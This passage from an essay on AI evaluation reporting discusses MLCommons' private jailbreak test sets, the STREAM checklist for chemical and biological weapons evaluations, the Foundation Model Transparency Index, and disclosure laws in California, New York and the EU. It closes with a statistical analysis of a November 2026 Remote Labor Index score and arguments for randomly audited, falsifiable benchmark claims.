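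This secrecy is meant partly to prevent misuse and partly to stop developers from training their models to recognise the specific prompts. Preventing misuse may be the weaker reason, since MLCommons took the attacks from published papers, practitioners' reports and community submissions. MLCommons handles the training risk in its ordinary safety test by splitting more than 24,000 prompts per language into a public practice set and a private official one.

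All eight models have public weights, so an approved auditor could repeat the test without asking any developer for access. Most strength claims can't be checked this way. The arrangement's weakness is that MLCommons decides which auditors to approve. An auditor chosen by someone else would be more convincing, especially since MLCommons consulted industry partners about what to publish, and staff of Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Nvidia are among the paper's contributors.

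A developer with a dangerous result could copy this division by publishing the summary figures and a list of what it withheld and why, and keeping the full record for reviewers. Evaluators who already work inside the company could review that record. For the cryptographic weaknesses announced in December 2026, a confidential review would have to replace nearly all public disclosure.

### STREAM and the Foundation Model Transparency Index

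The closest thing to a full reporting standard is STREAM, which McCaslin and colleagues proposed in 2025 after consulting experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies. Its first version covers tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The checklist has 28 items in six groups:

- **Relevance:** which threat the test concerns, what score would indicate danger or rule it out, and a sample question with an answer
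- **Construction and grading:** how many questions there are, how the testers score them, and who or what does the grading
- **Elicitation:** which version the testers used, which safeguards were on, and how they tried to get the model's best performance
- **Performance:** typical scores, the uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions
- **Baseline:** how people did on the same test, or why there is no human comparison
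- **Interpretation:** what the developer concluded, what would have proved it wrong, how long it had to study the results before release, and who disagreed

Most of these items would apply equally well to a claim about chess or mathematics. STREAM can still count an item as met if a developer leaves out a detail because it is sensitive, as long as the developer says so and a third party has vouched for the missing information.

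*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) used the checklist in October 2025 to compare the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of the 28 items are alternatives, such as the questions about human and automatic grading, so they amount to 23 criteria. Counting a criterion as met if any of the three reports met it, the reports met 16 at least partly and eight fully. No single test was documented as thoroughly. The best-documented test in o3's report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, compared with 11 of 23 for the best in the Opus 4 report and 5 of 19 for the best in the Gemini report.

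None of the companies met the other seven criteria. None gave a sample question, a full account of how it elicited the model's best performance, or a concrete statement of what result would have overturned its conclusions. Reed and colleagues chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available, so the rest of the industry was probably doing worse. All three reports came out before STREAM, so the companies had not ignored it.

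One of their examples shows how a test condition can hide an improvement. The Virology Capabilities Test asks models to find the faults in laboratory procedures. OpenAI used a multiple-choice version with a single correct option, and o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio, which designed the test, later ran a harder version that required the model to pick out every correct option, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. A reader of OpenAI's report would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at this task. OpenAI had stated which version it used, but SecureBio hadn't yet published its recommended method, so few readers could have seen why the choice mattered.

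Google DeepMind's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, Gemini was ahead of the experts on three of six tests and plausibly level with them on the others. That result is much more alarming than a modest gain over the previous Gemini. The comparison is imperfect because the experts had taken the harder form of the virology test.

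The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers a wider range of subjects in less depth. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators about topics such as training data, computing power, labour practices and effects on society. In the 2025 edition, which *GardenBench* still cited as the most recent in September 2026, 13 companies averaged about 41 points. IBM scored 95, Anthropic 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35 and Meta 31. The image company Midjourney and Elon Musk's xAI came last with 14 each.

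The index's average score had been 58 a year earlier. Part of the fall may come from changes in the indicators and in the companies covered, so the fall doesn't prove that each company became that much more secretive. The index is also a poor guide to individual claims. A company could earn most of its points for describing its data and suppliers without disclosing how many attempts a model made at a benchmark.

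### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risk. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their assessments of that risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They may redact trade secrets and information whose publication would endanger security, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as they can and keep the unredacted version for five years.

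New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to record their safety tests in enough detail for third parties to replicate them. Later amendments brought the law close to California's, requiring developers to publish a framework and summaries of risk assessments. But developers must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

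The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can use to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, asks for much more detail. A company that signs the code's safety chapter promises to give the EU's AI Office all relevant test results for models that pose a systemic risk. It must explain how it ran and scored the tests, how it elicited each model's abilities, and, where applicable, how the scores compare with people's scores. It must also supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test, and more if the AI Office asks.

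Five samples show a regulator what the test looks like but, by the calculation above, would usually include no example of a fault that affects one output in twenty, so the right to ask for more is the important part. The public sees less than the AI Office does, because companies need to publish only a summary, and only where that helps to assess or reduce the risk. Signing is also voluntary, and Meta declined to sign.

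All three sets of rules are about danger. California's law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which could apply to a developer that understated a model's ability to help make weapons. It would not have required OpenAI to disclose how many attempts o3 made at FrontierMath problems, or stopped Meta from advertising an unreleased model's Arena rating.

Even for danger, the frameworks may be too vague to enforce. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34%, Cohere's lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Many companies said only that they "may consider" a serious step such as pausing development. California can fine a company up to $1 million for violating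 its own framework, but such wording makes a violation hard to prove. A company that matched the best framework on every criterion would have scored 54%, so stronger commitments are possible.

Exaggerated claims about an AI product's strength fall under advertising law. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) expects companies to have evidence for factual claims about their products before making them. In April 2025 it announced a case against Workado, which had advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC's complaint, independent testing found 53% accuracy on general-purpose text, little better than guessing if half the texts came from AI. The FTC said the underlying model had been trained to classify only academic writing, so the advertisement had left out an important test condition.

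The FTC's settlement with Workado, made final in August 2025, bars the company from making claims about the accuracy of AI-content detectors unless it has competent and reliable evidence. Workado must keep that evidence for the FTC to inspect but doesn't have to publish it, so customers can't check it themselves. The same law could apply to a benchmark score in an advertisement for a language model. A score that was accurate for an unreleased version would be a harder case than Workado's, though US law on deceptive advertising considers an ad's overall impression as well as its literal words.

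### An example from November 2026

The Remote Labor Index measures how much freelance work AI agents can do. It contains 240 real projects completed by freelance professionals on Upwork, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. An agent receives the client's instructions and files, and graders compare its work with the professional's. The score is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good.

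On November 9, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort. The same table gave about 21% to Claude Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model, and to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. If the score covers all 240 projects, Fable 5.2 succeeded on 99 of them, and the formula from the first section gives

standard error = √( 0.4125 × 0.5875 / 240 ) ≈ 0.032

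The 95% interval runs from about 35% to 47.5%. A score of 21% has a standard error of 2.6 points, and the 20-point gap between Fable and each of the other two models has a standard error of about 4.1 points. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap about five times its standard error.

This calculation assumes that the graders scored every project. The figure fits that assumption, since 99 out of 240 is 41.25%. But about a quarter of percentages with one decimal place match some whole number out of 240, so the fit is only weak support.

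An earlier score shows why the number of projects matters. *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report from 新智元, explains that Fable 5's first result, 16.1% in July, covered only 218 projects because US export controls had interrupted the test. The Center for AI Safety, which developed the index with Scale Labs, disclosed this and said the score would still be 14.6% if Fable 5 had failed all 22 missing projects. A reader can also work out that it would be 23.8% if Fable 5 had succeeded on all 22. The center now gives 15.8%, which corresponds to 38 of 240 projects.

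The center's account of its own tests is a good model of what should accompany a score. The table compares that account with what a reader learns from the November figure alone.

| Fact | The center's account of its earlier tests | What 41.3% "at high effort" leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at extended reasoning settings | Nothing for Fable 5.2, if the version on sale took the test |
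| Grader | People, through Scale Labs | Whether people graded this run |
| Software | Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, with added computer control | What each company's model used |
| Spending limit per project | $150 for Fable 5 and $50 for the others | The limit for each model |
| Time limit | 24 hours | Whether it was the same |
| Attempts | A second agent criticises the work, and the first revises it | The number of revisions and complete runs |
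| Error | Not given, but easy to calculate | The number of projects graded |
| Outputs | Examples from three projects | What Fable 5.2 produced |

The grader could be the most important detail to disclose. The center built an automatic judge and adjusted it until its grades matched those of human graders on older models. On two newer models, its scores were far too high: 17.9% for GPT-5.5, compared with 6.3% from human graders, and 18.8% for Opus 4.8, compared with 8.3%. If a judge with the same bias had produced the 41.3%, human graders would have accepted only 14% to 18% of the projects. This is a strong reason to name the grader next to the score, though it is no reason to think that Anthropic used such a judge. The ranking would be more reliable than the score, because the automatic judge put the models in nearly the same order as people did.

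The spending limit affects the comparison between companies. In the earlier tests, Fable 5's limit per project was three times that of its rivals because its tokens cost more and it would otherwise have run out of money on many projects. The higher limit is defensible, but a customer with $50 to spend would want to know about it. A fixed dollar limit also complicates comparisons over time. Fable 5.2 is cheaper per token than Fable 5.1, so the same limit now buys more tokens, and some of the improvement on such a test could come from the lower price.

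One more paragraph of text would make the 41.3% interpretable. Anthropic or the graders could let readers inspect the result by releasing Fable 5.2's work on a random sample of projects, then retiring any secret ones from the test. A full re-run of the 240 projects would cost up to $36,000 at the earlier spending limit of $150 each, plus wages for graders who can use professional design software. Epoch AI or a large customer could afford that, but most readers could not.

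Outsiders can also test the same ability in a different way. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. This result is compatible with a score of 41.3% on freelance projects, since the tasks and the standard were different, but it shows that an employer can learn little from that score about whether Fable 5.2 could do some other job.

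### The danger of paperwork without verification

Critics can fairly object that long checklists produce documents without verifying what they say. A developer could satisfy every item in STREAM with invented numbers, because the checklist does not test whether a report is true. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their own scores, in which a company earns credit for writing down a commitment whether or not it keeps it. Long checklists may also favour the developers that least need help, because a company with a large compliance department can fill in forms more easily than a university group can.

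The objection is right about length. Someone reading about a new chess engine or a benchmark record doesn't need 28 items, let alone 65 or 100. The facts in the paragraph about Heron are enough for most purposes, and a developer that can't supply them probably shouldn't announce the score.

The objection is less convincing against disclosure of specific facts, because a specific statement can be shown to be false. A claim to "state-of-the-art reasoning" is too vague to disprove, but if a developer states that its model solved 240 of 400 questions with one try each, a re-run, a leaked log or a former employee could show otherwise. Epoch AI's lower score for o3 couldn't disprove OpenAI's, because OpenAI had never stated the conditions of its test.

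Checks of specific claims can also be occasional, as long as developers can't predict them. Suppose outsiders re-run one claim in ten, chosen at random, and that a re-run always exposes an inflated score. A developer that inflates one result then has a 10% chance of being caught, while one that inflates ten has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65). This deters inflation only if developers have promised access in advance, since they could otherwise refuse the re-runs they feared.

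A developer can make its claim harder to fake by stating what would prove it wrong. STREAM includes this item, and all three companies failed to meet it. Heron's developer could promise to withdraw the 60% figure if an independent group tested the same version on 400 new questions of the same kind and it scored below 53%. If the claim were accurate, a score that low would occur by chance only about once in 40 tests.
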